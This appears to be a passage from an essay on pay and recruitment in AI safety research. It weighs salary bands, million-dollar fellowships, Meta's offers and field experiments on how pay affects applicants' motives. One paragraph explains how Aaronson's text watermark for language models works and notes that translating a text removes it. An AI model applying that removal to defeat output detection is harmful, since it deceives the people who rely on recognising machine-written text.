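| Supply elasticity | Researchers at $300,000 | Pay bill | Cost of each additional researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 104 | $31m | $2.7m |
| 0.45 (the example above) | 120 | $36m | $800,000 |
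| 1 | 150 | $45m | $500,000 |
| 2 | 225 | $68m | $380,000 |

The $800,000 is an average over the 20 researchers. If the group raises pay only as much as it must to hire each one, the first costs about $640,000 and the last about $970,000, because each further raise is larger and goes to more people. The group might therefore do better to stop at 110 researchers and spend the rest of the money on computing or on finding candidates.

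Paying only new hires $300,000 would reduce the cost per additional researcher from $800,000 to $300,000, but it could cause resentment. In a 2017 survey of effective altruism leaders, about a third of respondents worried that paying a new hire more would force them to raise existing salaries too. If ten of the original 100 researchers left in protest, the group would gain only ten researchers for an extra $4 million, or $400,000 each. Ignoring the loss of experience, about 17 would have to leave before this approach cost more per additional researcher than raising everyone's pay.

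Raising everyone's pay looks better if it also helps the group keep good people. Suppose the raise prevents ten resignations a year, and replacing each person would have cost $100,000. The group then saves $1 million a year, which lowers the cost of each additional researcher from $800,000 to $750,000.

Better staff would matter far more. If better researchers stay and stronger ones apply, the average researcher might become 10 per cent more productive. The group's 120 researchers would then do as much as 132 did before, and the extra $16 million would buy the work of 32 researchers at $500,000 each. With a 20 per cent improvement, the cost would fall to about $364,000 per researcher.

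A donor who funds several groups also needs to know where the new researchers come from. If ten of the 20 leave other safety groups that don't replace them, those groups save $2 million in salaries, so the field gains ten researchers for $14 million, or $1.4 million each. An advertisement that reaches ten qualified people outside the field could therefore be worth more than a large raise.

### What employers said a recent hire was worth

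Even $800,000 might be a fair salary for a researcher whose work is worth more than that. In 2018, 80,000 Hours surveyed 37 people, mostly leaders of effective altruism organisations, some of which worked on AI, and asked how much their employees were worth to them. The respondents rated their organisations' shortage of talent at 2.8 out of 4 and their shortage of money at 1.5 (*What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism*, 2018).

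A survey asked employers how much money they would need today to accept that a typical recent hire could not work for them, or for anyone else, for the next three years. They usually wanted several hundred thousand dollars for a junior hire and over $1 million for a senior one.

These answers became well known, but 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) warned readers not to rely on them when choosing a career. Most respondents seemed to have thought about the question for only a couple of minutes. It is easier to imagine losing a colleague than to think of everything $1 million could buy, and leaders may want to believe that the people they chose are exceptional. A group with more money than it can use would want a large sum to give up even an ordinary employee. The answers also included the cost of finding and training people, which employers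 have already paid for recent hires but not for future ones.

Some employees may still be worth far more than others. In one example from 80,000 Hours, three candidates would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and each would take up $100,000 of a manager's time. Their net value is therefore $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The first candidate produces 36 per cent more than the second but adds five times as much net value. By the same reasoning, an employer can justify paying much more for somebody who needs little supervision.

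A later survey asked organisations how much more they valued their first choice for a job than their second, which is a more relevant question for setting pay. The average difference was about $51,000 for junior posts and $455,000 for senior ones. An employer who believed these figures should pay no more than $51,000 extra, in total, to secure its first choice for a junior post.

Respondents to the same survey valued one more person of junior-hire quality joining the movement at about $2 million. A critic pointed out that this was 40 times the $51,000, and that 40 jobs of three years each would take 121 years. The surveyors replied that it was fairer to compare the $2 million with the value of filling the job at all, which gave a ratio of about five. That ratio is more plausible, but the survey answers are still quick guesses about hypothetical choices.

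### Choosing a pay band

Suppose a safety group already has four research engineers on $200,000 each and wants a fifth.

1. The group asks several people who could do the job what they would earn elsewhere, and keeps cash and shares separate. It finds that other nonprofits pay $180,000 and companies pay $330,000 in cash.
2. It chooses a starting figure between the two. A third of the way up is $230,000, and Lightcone's rule gives $231,000.
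3. It sets a band around that figure, say $210,000 to $250,000, and decides what earns the higher amount, such as running experiments without supervision. Two engineers who do the same work should then earn similar amounts, whatever they earned before.
4. It adds the raises that the existing engineers will expect. Bringing all four up to $230,000 costs $120,000, so the fifth engineer really costs $350,000 a year, before payroll taxes.
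5. It compares this with other ways to get the same work done, such as paying for more computing, hiring a contractor or spending $50,000 on a wider search for candidates.
6. It publishes the band, asks everyone who declines an offer why they did, and reviews the figures every year.

Pay is probably too low if preferred candidates decline because of the salary, if experienced staff leave for similar work at better-paying organisations, or if hardly anyone with children applies. An unfilled post is weaker evidence, because too few people may have seen the advertisement or the group may have a bad reputation as an employer.

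Pay may be too high if dozens of qualified people apply for every post and most would have accepted much less. It may also be too high if new staff come mainly from other safety groups, or if employees have lost interest in the work but stay because nobody else would pay them as much. A group that is unsure can advertise an unfilled post again with a salary 20 per cent higher, using the same channels and work test, and count how many more people from outside the field pass.

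## Offering millions to leading researchers from other fields and companies

Some people think AI safety groups should offer salaries far above any ordinary pay band to a few of the world's best mathematicians, physicists and AI developers. At $5 million a year, one such hire would cost about as much as 21 of Lightcone's core staff.

### Colbourn's fellowship

In *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, Colbourn (2023) proposed a detailed version of this idea. He would invite winners of Nobel Prizes and the Fields Medal (the best-known prize in mathematics), champion programmers and the most sought-after engineers. To avoid relying on prizes alone, he would also ask leading alignment researchers whom they would choose for a dream team. His examples include the mathematician Terence Tao and the programmer Gennady Korotkevich.

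Each fellow would receive about $5 million for a year's work, whatever they found. Colbourn would pay far more if necessary, or accept as little as three months. He expects that people who don't want luxuries might still want money for scholarships or a new institute in their own subject. The fellows' employers could also receive money. For example, the University of California, Los Angeles might get $5 million for releasing Tao, who would get $10 million.

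Colbourn thinks the offer should come from prestigious universities or institutes, because academics might dismiss a lone cryptocurrency millionaire as a crank. It would start with a two-week retreat, with families welcome. Guests would spend the first week reading and the second talking to alignment researchers. Those who became seriously interested could take a year's sabbatical, work mostly from home and report their progress in private. If a retreat for 50 people cost $1 million and five of them took the sabbatical, the total would be $26 million, and the funder would have met all five before paying the large sums.

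He recognises that the money could attract people who care little about the problem, and that some fellows might move on to capabilities research. Others might produce clever but irrelevant work that everyone feels obliged to take seriously. He would therefore ask for a rough research plan before the year begins.

Colbourn wrote the proposal between November 2021 and November 2022 and was about to publish it when FTX collapsed. He had approached people and organisations who could have run the fellowship, but none wanted to try even the retreat, which he attributes partly to fear of the risks. When he published the proposal in March 2023, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had convinced him that a worldwide moratorium on developing AGI was more urgent, though he still hoped somebody would try the fellowship. In a later comment he was more sceptical that the fellowship would succeed, and called PauseAI, which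 campaigns for a moratorium, the best idea of 2024.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already rejected the idea of paying famous geniuses $5 million each in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His argument has several steps:

1. People usually earn a reputation for genius in fields where they quickly find out whether their work is right. They may do worse on alignment, where the first clear sign of failure could be a catastrophe.
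2. They chose fields in which others could easily see their talent, even if humanity needed them more elsewhere.
3. As newcomers, they would not know which difficulties matter, and could not tell good alignment research from bad.
4. Funders could not tell either, so they would not know whom to keep paying.

Yudkowsky thinks the field already rewards researchers for choosing problems they can appear to succeed at. He expects another billion dollars to produce "mostly noise".

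The fourth step matters most. If funders could recognise good work, they could hire 20 famous people for $100 million, keep the two who did well and treat the money spent on the rest as the cost of finding them. Yudkowsky claims that funders would need him to check everything, and that he lacks the stamina to do so. His objection is hard to test because he could dismiss any success that other people recognised. It is also less convincing for problems with measurable results, such as the ten faults that Chen and colleagues gave their AI agents.

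He concedes that very talented people have a better chance than most, especially if they are in their twenties, genuinely interested and have read the existing work. He is also slightly more hopeful about large prizes for good work already done. But for a researcher with a 5 per cent chance of success, a prize would have to be $100 million to match the expected value of Colbourn's $5 million, and somebody would still have to judge the work. Colbourn suggests combining the two approaches by paying $5 million for a year's work on a well-defined problem and another $5 million for solving it.

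Colbourn's main reply is that Yudkowsky may be right, but somebody should find out by trying. He admits that success in one field does not always transfer to another, since Michael Jordan never became a top baseball player. But he thinks the person with the best record is still the best bet if a funder does not know which unknown person would do better. That is a reasonable way to choose between two outsiders, but it does not show that one famous outsider is worth more than 21 ordinary researchers who already know the field.

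Some groups had apparently tried smaller offers. In a 2022 online discussion about why AI safety groups did not hire more people, one participant reported that leading academics had received offers of more than $500,000 a year. According to this participant, those in machine learning and computer science were used to such offers and often refused. Some people reacted badly, and might have seen the money as a kind of bribe. In another discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI would pay Tao if he wanted to work on the problem, but that Yudkowsky's advisers had always said people at that level cannot be paid to work on something that does not interest them.

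These reports are second-hand, and the participant who described the offers said that nobody had made them on a large scale. The offers were about a tenth the size of Colbourn's. Computer science professors who stay at universities have often already turned down high pay, so they are probably harder to tempt with money than most people. Even so, the refusals fit Myers's finding that it takes a lot of money to get scientists to change topics.

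Colbourn points to two employers that attracted eminent mathematicians. The hedge fund Renaissance Technologies hired several from universities, and the Chinese technology company Huawei recruited four winners of the Fields Medal. But Huawei's recruits continued work close to their earlier research, and a hedge fund soon learns whether its ideas make money. The two cases show that employers can recruit such people, but they don't resolve Yudkowsky's doubt about what those recruits would achieve in alignment.

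### Scott Aaronson's two years at OpenAI

Scott Aaronson, a prominent computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who studies what quantum computers can and cannot do, took up alignment after people asked him directly. In 2022 readers of his blog asked what would persuade him to work on it. According to Aaronson's *OpenAI!*, he replied that he needed an interesting technical question, even a small one, that he might be able to answer, and that money was not the main consideration. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, read the reply and asked whether he was serious. Aaronson took a year's leave to work on alignment, later extended to two, and kept 30 per cent of his time for quantum research.

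Colbourn thought a serious offer seemed to have been enough. But Aaronson had known about the arguments for AI risk since about 2005 and had started his doctorate in AI. By 2022, systems such as GPT-3 had made the danger seem less like science fiction to him. His former student Paul Christiano had also laid the foundations of a mathematical approach to alignment. Christiano had moved from quantum computing to AI safety early in his career, so he resembles the young, interested researchers in Yudkowsky's concession. Aaronson's case alone doesn't show whether a different salary would have changed his decision.

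Aaronson's best-known result at OpenAI was a way to watermark text written by a language model. To write each word, a model calculates how likely each possible next word is, then picks one at random. Aaronson's method replaces the random choice with one that depends on a secret key. Suppose the model makes 100 choices between two equally likely words. Ordinary text would match the key's choices about 50 times, while watermarked text would match all 100. Anyone with the key could spot the difference, but other readers could not, because each word keeps its original probability.

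Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment*, based on a talk he gave in October 2025, reports that OpenAI never used the watermarking method, partly because it feared losing customers who disliked watermarks. Google DeepMind adopted a very similar one but gives few people access to the detection tool. A student can remove the watermark by asking for an essay in French and translating it into English. Some alignment researchers told Aaronson that they cared about stopping a superintelligence, not about students who cheat. He replied that watermarking raises the deeper question of whether an AI's output can always be made recognisable.

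OpenAI later broke up the Superalignment team, which Aaronson belonged to. In *Openness on OpenAI*, which he wrote in 2024 after Leike and another of the team's leaders resigned, he called his 15 years of mostly avoiding AI risk a huge mistake. He returned to his university and continued to work on alignment, and Open Philanthropy gave him a large grant to build up a group of students and postdocs there.

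One of his undergraduates, John Dunbar, worked with him on a question Christiano had raised. Christiano wants to know whether, when a neural network never gives a certain bad output, its internal numbers always contain some short piece of evidence that distinguishes it from a random network. Aaronson and Dunbar worked out which kinds of random network the question makes sense for, but they have not answered it.

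Aaronson told his audience that he still had no systematic answer to what theorists could contribute to alignment, only a collection of problems where they might help. He said his main difficulty was finding good problems. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that newcomers struggle to see where the important difficulties lie, and counts against Colbourn's hope that a week of reading might be enough to begin. But the offer brought more than two years of Aaronson's work, since he stayed with the subject and now trains other people in it.

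### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, which the British institute UK AISI opened in July 2025, also recruits academics from other disciplines, but offers them research grants rather than millions in pay. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 of them and chose the first 60 recipients in February 2026. The grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. If the 60 projects received the whole £27 million, they would average £450,000 each. The £27 million would pay for fewer than seven of Colbourn's fellows for a year.

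Several of the teams apply methods they already know. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. With their colleagues, they are now examining how AI systems adapt to users, and whether developers could make them safer by controlling what the systems remember. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could help developers predict what kind of model they will get.

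AISI also gives newcomers some guidance. Shortlisted applicants worked on their full proposals with an AISI research sponsor for four weeks, and expert reviewers then assessed the proposals. This partly addresses Yudkowsky's concern about newcomers, because a sponsor can steer them away from a bad question before they spend a year on it. But the reviewers could judge only plans, so his concern about recognising good results remains.

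The 800 applications outnumber the roughly 600 people counted in technical AI safety in 2025. Many academics will evidently consider working on alignment for an ordinary grant, although some probably relabelled work they were already doing. About seven in eight applications failed to reach the shortlist. Some successful applicants already worked on AI, such as LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

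The grants are too recent to judge fairly by their results. AISI had planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026, but later announced in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year. Donors could therefore look at the 41 shortlisted projects that AISI did not fund. At £450,000 each, all 41 would cost about £18 million, less than the cost of five of Colbourn's fellows. Some probably deserved to be rejected, but AISI has already done much of the work of identifying those.

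### Meta's offers and the $7 billion estimate

Donors could also try to hire researchers from AI companies, as Meta did in 2025. In *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money*, the pseudonymous writer GradientDissenter used Meta's reported offers to estimate the cost. In the most optimistic case, donors might hire 50 exceptional people at $100 million a year each ($5 billion) and 200 less senior people at $10 million each ($2 billion). The total of $7 billion is nearly four times what philanthropists expect to commit to AI safety in 2026. GradientDissenter offered it as a rough guide to how much donors could spend on such hiring, and thought they had much better options at the time.

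Sam Altman claimed in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff $100 million signing bonuses and that none of his best people had accepted, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Within weeks, several OpenAI researchers joined Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, who became chief scientist of its new AI laboratory. But at least two recruits had returned to OpenAI by the end of August. GradientDissenter's impression is that Meta attracted little top talent for the money, because many researchers are loyal to their employers and the best are already rich.

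The Meta case therefore gives little support to the assumption that 50 exceptional people would accept. Safety groups might do better than Meta, since preventing a catastrophe is a more inspiring reason to move than joining a rival company. They might also do worse, because some researchers enjoy making AI more capable. Refusals would not waste much money, because donors only pay the people who accept. If half as many accepted, the cost would fall to $3.5 billion.

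The price is just as uncertain. The table shows how the estimate changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| GradientDissenter's estimate | $7bn |
| $100 million buys four years of a senior person's work instead of one | $3.25bn |
| Half as many people accept | $3.5bn |
| Rival employers push all the salaries up by 50 per cent | $10.5bn |
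| The 600 existing technical staff also receive $10 million each | $13bn |

GradientDissenter expects the price to rise with the value of AI companies. Donors who own shares in those companies would also become richer, so the hiring might be no less affordable for them. The last row is an extreme case, but experienced safety researchers would probably ask for more if newcomers earned 50 times as much.

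The estimate also assumes that the 50 senior people could manage at most 200 junior ones, or four each. Meta's managers and their staff could continue the kind of work they already did, but many of the 50 in a safety group would be learning a new subject while supervising four others who were also learning it. If only 20 of them could do this well, the group could take on only 80 junior people, and the total cost would fall to $5.8 billion.

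GradientDissenter also worries that good capabilities researchers may not be good at safety research, which needs somewhat different skills and may interest them less. Meta hired people to build AI models, which they were already good at, so even if its new laboratory were a great success, donors would learn little about how the same people would do at alignment.

The 250 recruits would cost an average of $28 million each. In the earlier example of a group that raises everyone's pay, an additional researcher cost $800,000, so each recruit would have to be worth about 35 of those researchers. A donor might still think this worthwhile because every recruit also stops working on capabilities. One guess is that fewer than 1,000 people are responsible for most of the progress in general AI capabilities. If so, hiring 250 of them might slow that progress. But the companies would try to replace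 them and could afford to make counter-offers.

It would be much cheaper to start with people at AI companies who already want to work on safety but would lose valuable shares if they left. If 20 of them each needed $3 million to make up for the loss, a donor could hire them all for $60 million, less than Meta reportedly offered a single researcher.

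## Checking whom higher pay and easier money attract

A donor who offers $3 million each to people at AI companies who already want to work on safety has to check who really wants to. Employers who pay ordinary salaries have the same problem. Suppose ten people who care about preventing a catastrophe apply for a job that pays $150,000. At $300,000 the same ten apply, along with twenty who mainly want the money. The higher salary harms hiring only if the employer can't tell the original ten from the others, or if it puts some of the ten off.

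How much a person's motives matter depends on the work. If an engineer's software doesn't run, colleagues will notice within days, whatever the engineer's motives. A researcher who studies the goals of future AI systems can choose a question because it will make an impressive paper, and years may pass before anyone notices that the question didn't matter.

### Motivation when nobody can measure success

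*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models organisations that pursue a mission instead of profit, such as charities and government departments. Employees who share the mission work hard for its sake, so their employer has less need for strong financial incentives.

A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose a researcher decides how hard to work, and e is the resulting chance that her project succeeds. Her effort costs her e² ÷ 2, measured in millions of dollars. Her employer pays a bonus b if the project succeeds, and she values success at θ for its own sake. She chooses e to make this expression as large as possible:

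e × (b + θ) − e² ÷ 2

The answer is e = b + θ. If success is worth π to the employer, its expected gain is e × (π − b), which is largest when:

b = (π − θ) ÷ 2

Suppose success is worth $800,000 to the employer (π). For a researcher who does not care about the mission, the best bonus is $400,000, and she succeeds 40 per cent of the time. For one who values success at $400,000, the best bonus is $200,000, and she succeeds 60 per cent of the time. After paying the bonus, the employer can expect to gain $160,000 from the first researcher and $360,000 from the second.

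Now suppose nobody can tell whether the project succeeded, so the employer cannot pay a bonus for success. The researcher who cares still succeeds 40 per cent of the time, while the other has no reason to try. Real employees also work out of habit, pride and fear of dismissal, so the example exaggerates the contrast. But it shows why an employer should worry more about motives in conceptual alignment research than in work on faults that researchers can already measure. A fixed salary does not change anyone's effort in the example. It affects only who takes the job.

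In Besley and Ghatak's model, hiring people who share the employer's mission can also entrench conservatism. An alignment group that hires only people who accept its theory of the problem may be slow to give that theory up.

### Low pay as a test of values

One essay in the effective altruism debate warned that high salaries would attract people who care less about altruism. These people might choose research questions because they found them interesting, then hire others like themselves, until the organisation no longer aimed to do the most good. The essay favoured moderate pay over low pay, and its main concern was salaries above $150,000 or 120 per cent of the market rate. It made an exception for people who expect AGI soon, since they might reasonably accept less committed colleagues in return for faster progress.

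Stefan Schubert replied that accepting low pay is a poor test of values. Some highly committed people will not work for a low salary, and many people from ordinary charities who care little about effectiveness would accept one. He and his colleagues had surveyed the general public and found only a weak correlation between willingness to give to others and willingness to choose the most effective way of helping.

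That correlation was about 0.24. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 58 per cent of the more generous half of the population would also be in the half that cares more about effectiveness, compared with 50 per cent if the traits were unrelated. A critic replied that 0.24 is fairly large for personality research, and that a similar measure of generosity gave 0.39, which would raise the 58 per cent to 63. The critic also pointed out that the researchers chose their questions partly because the answers predicted interest in effective altruism, which could distort the correlation in either direction. Even at 63 per cent, an employer who selected for generosity would often choose people who care little about effectiveness. The survey included no questions about salaries, so it tests Schubert's claim only indirectly.

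The essay's author accepted much of this but still thought low pay had some value as a filter, because recruiters find it hard to distinguish an applicant whose altruism is seven out of ten from one whose altruism is eight.

### Who applies when pay rises

Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, give a reason why high pay doesn't necessarily attract less committed staff. People with more ability can usually earn more elsewhere, so they apply for a modestly paid job only if they care a lot about it. The table assumes that people apply if the salary plus the value they place on the mission exceeds what they could earn elsewhere, and shows how much each applicant must value the mission.

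| Pay elsewhere | If the job pays $120,000 | If the job pays $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $30,000 | Nothing |
| $250,000 | $130,000 | $50,000 |
| $400,000 | $280,000 | $200,000 |
| $480,000 | $360,000 | $280,000 |

At the higher salary, someone who could earn $150,000 elsewhere may apply without caring about the mission. But the raise also attracts someone who could earn $480,000 elsewhere and values the mission at $280,000, which is how much the applicant who could earn $400,000 had to value it at the lower salary. An employer can therefore raise pay and still hire people who care about the mission if it picks the most able applicants, but it will hire more people who don't care if it picks at random.

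This works only if the employer can recognise ability and people who are good at the job could also earn high pay elsewhere. That is plausible for research engineers but less so for conceptual researchers, whose talents companies may not reward. The salary must also stay below what the best applicants could earn at a company. Lightcone's rule of paying 30 per cent less than industry keeps every salary below that level, so an engineer who could earn $400,000 still gives up $120,000 a year.

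### A higher salary in Mexico

*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) tested how salary affects who applies for public jobs. In 2011 the Mexican government was hiring 350 people to improve public services in some of the country's poorest and most violent areas. It advertised the job at 5,000 pesos a month, then about $500, in 65 randomly chosen places, and at 3,750 pesos in 41 others. The 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam that measured their intelligence, personality and commitment to public service.

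The higher salary attracted applicants who scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test and 0.09 higher on motivation for public service, according to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by a network of researchers who run such experiments. The difference in motivation is small, since the average applicant at the higher salary was more motivated than about 54 per cent of those at the lower one. But critics of high pay predict a difference in the opposite direction.

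Higher pay also helped to fill the posts. Of the people offered the lower salary, 43 per cent accepted, compared with 58 per cent of those offered the higher one. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi estimate a supply elasticity of about two. In the earlier example of a group that raised everyone's pay from $200,000 to $300,000, each additional researcher cost $380,000 at that elasticity.

The experiment's main weakness is its measure of motivation, because applicants who want a job have a reason to claim that they care about public service. It also did not test how well anyone performed after being hired. Neither salary required much sacrifice, since both were a little more than most applicants were used to. Applicants at the lower salary had earned about 3,700 pesos in their previous jobs, and those at the higher salary about 4,500. An AI safety group, by contrast, usually offers its best candidates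 far less than they could earn elsewhere.

### Career prospects in Zambia

Ashraf and colleagues followed community health workers in Zambia from recruitment into the job. The government created the post in 2010 and wanted two workers in each of 167 rural communities. In half of the 48 participating districts, chosen at random, recruitment posters advertised the chance to "boost your career" and rise to better-paid posts such as nurse. In the other half, they advertised the chance to serve the community. No poster mentioned the salary, so the experiment tests the attraction of a career and the higher pay it might bring later.

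The government then trained all the recruits together for a year and told them about the same career prospects. To check that this had worked, the researchers had each recruit divide 50 beans among cards that named benefits of the job. On arrival, recruits from the career districts gave 38 per cent more weight to career prospects than the others did, but after the training the two groups gave similar answers. Everybody now had the same incentives, so differences in their later work should mostly reflect who had applied.

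The researchers interviewed 1,585 applicants. Those who had seen the career posters had better school exam results than the others (24.8 points against 23.3), and more of them hoped for a higher post (25 per cent against 19). They scored lower on concern for the community (2.34 against 2.51), a measure that combined how closely they identified with the community and whether they expected to stay in it. Ashraf and colleagues describe them as less prosocial, meaning less concerned with helping others, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

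Local panels then chose two people for each community. Those chosen scored 2.55 in both groups, while the career group kept its lead in exam results. If the panels had picked at random, the career group would typically have scored 2.46 and the other group 2.54. The panels gave most weight to skills, and the most skilled applicants in both groups were about equally caring.

Over the next 18 months, the career group made 94 (29 per cent) more household visits per person than the other group, which averaged 319. The two groups reported similar hours, so the career group seems to have used its time better. In the communities it served, 25 per cent fewer young children were underweight than in the other group's communities. The health workers reported their own visits by text message, which would be a serious weakness on its own, but clinic records and a household survey broadly agreed with their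 reports.

Recruits who quit during their first year of service had to pay the government a month's wages for each month they had not worked. After that year, those who hoped for promotion could leave without paying, but they stayed at about the same rate as the other group. By 2019 only five of the original 307 health workers had applied for training for a higher post. An AI safety group cannot count on keeping its staff this way, because the Zambian recruits had few other skilled jobs to go to, while an AI company may want to hire a safety researcher after a year.

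### Advertised earnings in Uganda

Deserranno (2019) found in *Financial Incentives as Signals* that higher advertised earnings had a worse effect in Uganda. BRAC, a large charity, was recruiting women to visit households in their villages, give health advice and sell products such as soap and salt. The women received no salary but kept a profit on what they sold. Most of the detail is in an earlier version of the study, her doctoral thesis *Essays in Development Economics* (Deserranno, 2015).

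In each of 315 villages, BRAC advertised the job with one of three randomly assigned leaflets. One stated that health workers earned "up to" 200,000 shillings a month, another that they earned an average of 30,000, and the third that they earned at least 7,000. All three were true, and every recruit received the same terms. An average of three women applied for each post in villages with the first leaflet and two in villages with the third, according to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*.

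Women who had never volunteered in health care were three times as likely to apply when they saw the highest figure as when they saw the lowest, while women who had volunteered were 36 per cent less likely to apply. Among the 301 women BRAC chose, those recruited with the highest figure gave 55 per cent less when they could donate privately to a health charity. Donating costs the giver money, so it is better evidence of motivation than the Mexican questionnaire.

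Deserranno tested the reason separately by showing the leaflets to 6,844 women in other villages and asking half of them what they thought of the job. About 40 per cent of those who saw the lowest advertised earnings thought that health workers did the job mainly for the money, compared with 47 per cent of those who saw the highest. The leaflets described the same duties, so the difference in opinion came from the advertised earnings.

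Within two years, about 33 per cent of the women recruited with the highest figure had quit, compared with about 19 per cent of those recruited with the lowest. The women recruited with the lowest figure also did more health checks on mothers and received better ratings. But a woman who expected 200,000 shillings and earned 30,000 has a good reason to quit even if she cares about the work. Deserranno writes that the change in who applied largely explains the difference in quitting. Her adjustment for the women's motivation supports a weaker claim, since it reduces the difference by only 40 per cent.

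### Why the results differ

| | Mexico | Zambia | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| What differed | Salary | Career prospects | Advertised earnings |
| Applicants for each post | 6.4 | 7.4 | 2 to 3 |
| Motivation of applicants at the better offer | Slightly higher | Lower, but possibly by chance | Lower |
| Motivation of the people chosen | Not compared | The same | Lower |
| Later work | Not tested | Better | Worse |

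Deserranno suggests one possible explanation. The jobs in Mexico and Zambia were salaried government posts with one type of task and a well-known recruiter, so better terms should not have changed what people thought the work was for. BRAC was new to the Ugandan villages, and its health workers also sold goods, so villagers who read about high earnings could reasonably conclude that the job was mainly about selling.

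The number of applicants probably mattered too. A Zambian panel could usually choose two people from several interviewees, while BRAC often had to choose one from two or three. BRAC recruited only from its own small lending groups, with about 15 literate members each, so high pay could not bring in talented people from elsewhere. The applicants' education hardly differed between the leaflets, so BRAC lost some motivated applicants without gaining more educated ones.

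A well-known safety organisation that receives many applications resembles the Zambian government more than BRAC. AISI, for example, had about 13 applications for each of its 60 alignment grants. But a new nonprofit that offers an enormous salary to people who have never heard of it could have BRAC's problem. That may be one reason some academics reportedly reacted badly to offers of more than $500,000 a year. All three experiments involved jobs in poor areas that paid a few hundred dollars a month or less, so they are better evidence of how pay can affect selection than of how large the effect would be among AI researchers.

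### Scientists who accept less money

Many researchers accept lower pay in return for scientific freedom. When postdoctoral biologists received several job offers, the employers who let them do more science tended to offer less money. The pattern appears only in comparisons between offers to the same person, probably because the most able scientists get offers with both more freedom and more money. This hides the trade-off in comparisons between different people.

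Scientists vary a great deal in how much extra pay they would want to give up the freedom to publish. *The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, asked how much more an industry job would have to pay if it restricted publishing. Some would have accepted this for no extra pay. Those who valued publishing as a way to advance knowledge wanted more money than those who valued it mainly for their careers. More able and better-trained scientists also wanted more.

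A safety nonprofit could compete with an AI company by letting its researchers publish, which would appeal most to able people who care about knowledge. The nonprofit would lose part of this advantage if it had to keep dangerous results private. But a scientist who takes a pay cut in order to publish may love science without wanting to prevent extinction, and may be just as happy to publish work that makes AI more powerful.

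### When payment changes the people already there

High pay could also weaken the motivation of people who already do the work. Another experiment with health workers in Uganda, *When financial incentives backfire* (2020), comes close to testing this. It randomly assigned some workers to sell a treatment for childhood diarrhoea door to door and keep the profits, and others to deliver it free. The sellers had a stronger financial incentive but visited substantially fewer households.

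This may not be crowding out in the strict sense, which requires the workers themselves to care less about the task. Interviews suggested that neighbours disapproved of the sellers and appreciated the people who brought free medicine, so a seller might dislike knocking on doors while caring as much as ever about sick children. The experiment also provides little evidence about researchers on a fixed salary, because it compared selling medicine with giving it away.

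The Zambian experiment provides some evidence against crowding out. The recruits who had answered the community posters learned during training that the job offered a career. If this had put them off the job, many should have left, but only 4 per cent dropped out that year. Ashraf and colleagues also cite research in which better chances of promotion made Indian civil servants more effective. They concede that their own results could still include some crowding out, if learning about the career made these recruits work less without making them quit.

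In AI safety, crowding out is more plausible for work people now do unpaid, such as reviewing a stranger's paper or advising a student. A full salary is less likely to weaken motivation, because most researchers cannot work full-time without one.

### A screening example

Whether a larger and more mixed pool of applicants is better depends on how well the employer can select from it. Suppose a safety group gets 100 applicants at a low salary, of whom 60 care about the mission. At a high salary it gets 200, of whom 80 care. In interviews, it passes 80 per cent of those who care and 30 per cent of the rest.

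| | Low pay | High pay |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 200 |
| Share who care | 60% | 40% |
| People who care and pass | 48 | 64 |
| Others who pass | 12 | 36 |
| Total who pass | 60 | 100 |
| Share of those passing who care | 80% | 64% |

If the group has 20 posts and picks at random from the people who pass, it can expect to hire 16 who care at the low salary and about 13 at the high one. With 100 posts, it can fill only 60 at the low salary, and 48 of those people will care. At the high salary it fills all 100, and 64 of them will care. With these numbers, the high salary brings in more people who care only if the group hires more than 75. It then also employs at least 27 people who don't care, compared with 12 at the low salary.

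A group with only 20 posts needs another reason to pay more, such as attracting more able staff. The next table shows how much more able, on average, the staff hired at the high salary must be to achieve as much in total as those hired at the low salary. The table leaves out the cost of the higher salaries.

| What a person who doesn't care achieves, compared with one who does | Extra ability needed at high pay |
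|---|---|
| The same | None |
| Half as much | 10% |
| Nothing | 25% |
| Harm half as large as the other's benefit | 52% |
| Harm as large as the other's benefit | 114% |

For engineers whose work is easy to check, one of the first two rows is probably right, and a good salary could easily make up the difference. The last two rows describe work in which a careless or dishonest result could lead a company to believe that a dangerous model is safe. A group hiring for such work should be much more cautious about attracting people whose motives it cannot judge.

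Better screening also helps. If only 13 per cent of the people who don't care passed the interviews, instead of 30, the share who care in the high-pay group would reach 80 per cent, the same as in the low-pay group. Alternatively, a second test as accurate as the first would raise the share to 91 per cent at low pay and 83 per cent at high pay. This assumes the tests make different mistakes, but an applicant who has learned what to say in one interview will probably do well in the next.

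In the example, ability and motivation are also assumed to be unrelated among the people who pass. If the most able applicants are also the most motivated, as in Ashraf and colleagues' model, the group can do better than these figures by selecting people for ability.

### Complaints in 2022 and how much they prove

In 2022, when money from FTX made grants easier to get, people in effective altruism complained that applicants were exaggerating their commitment to get funded. These complaints are anecdotal and do not show how many applicants did this, whether it fooled funders, or whether a larger share of applicants did it as funding grew.

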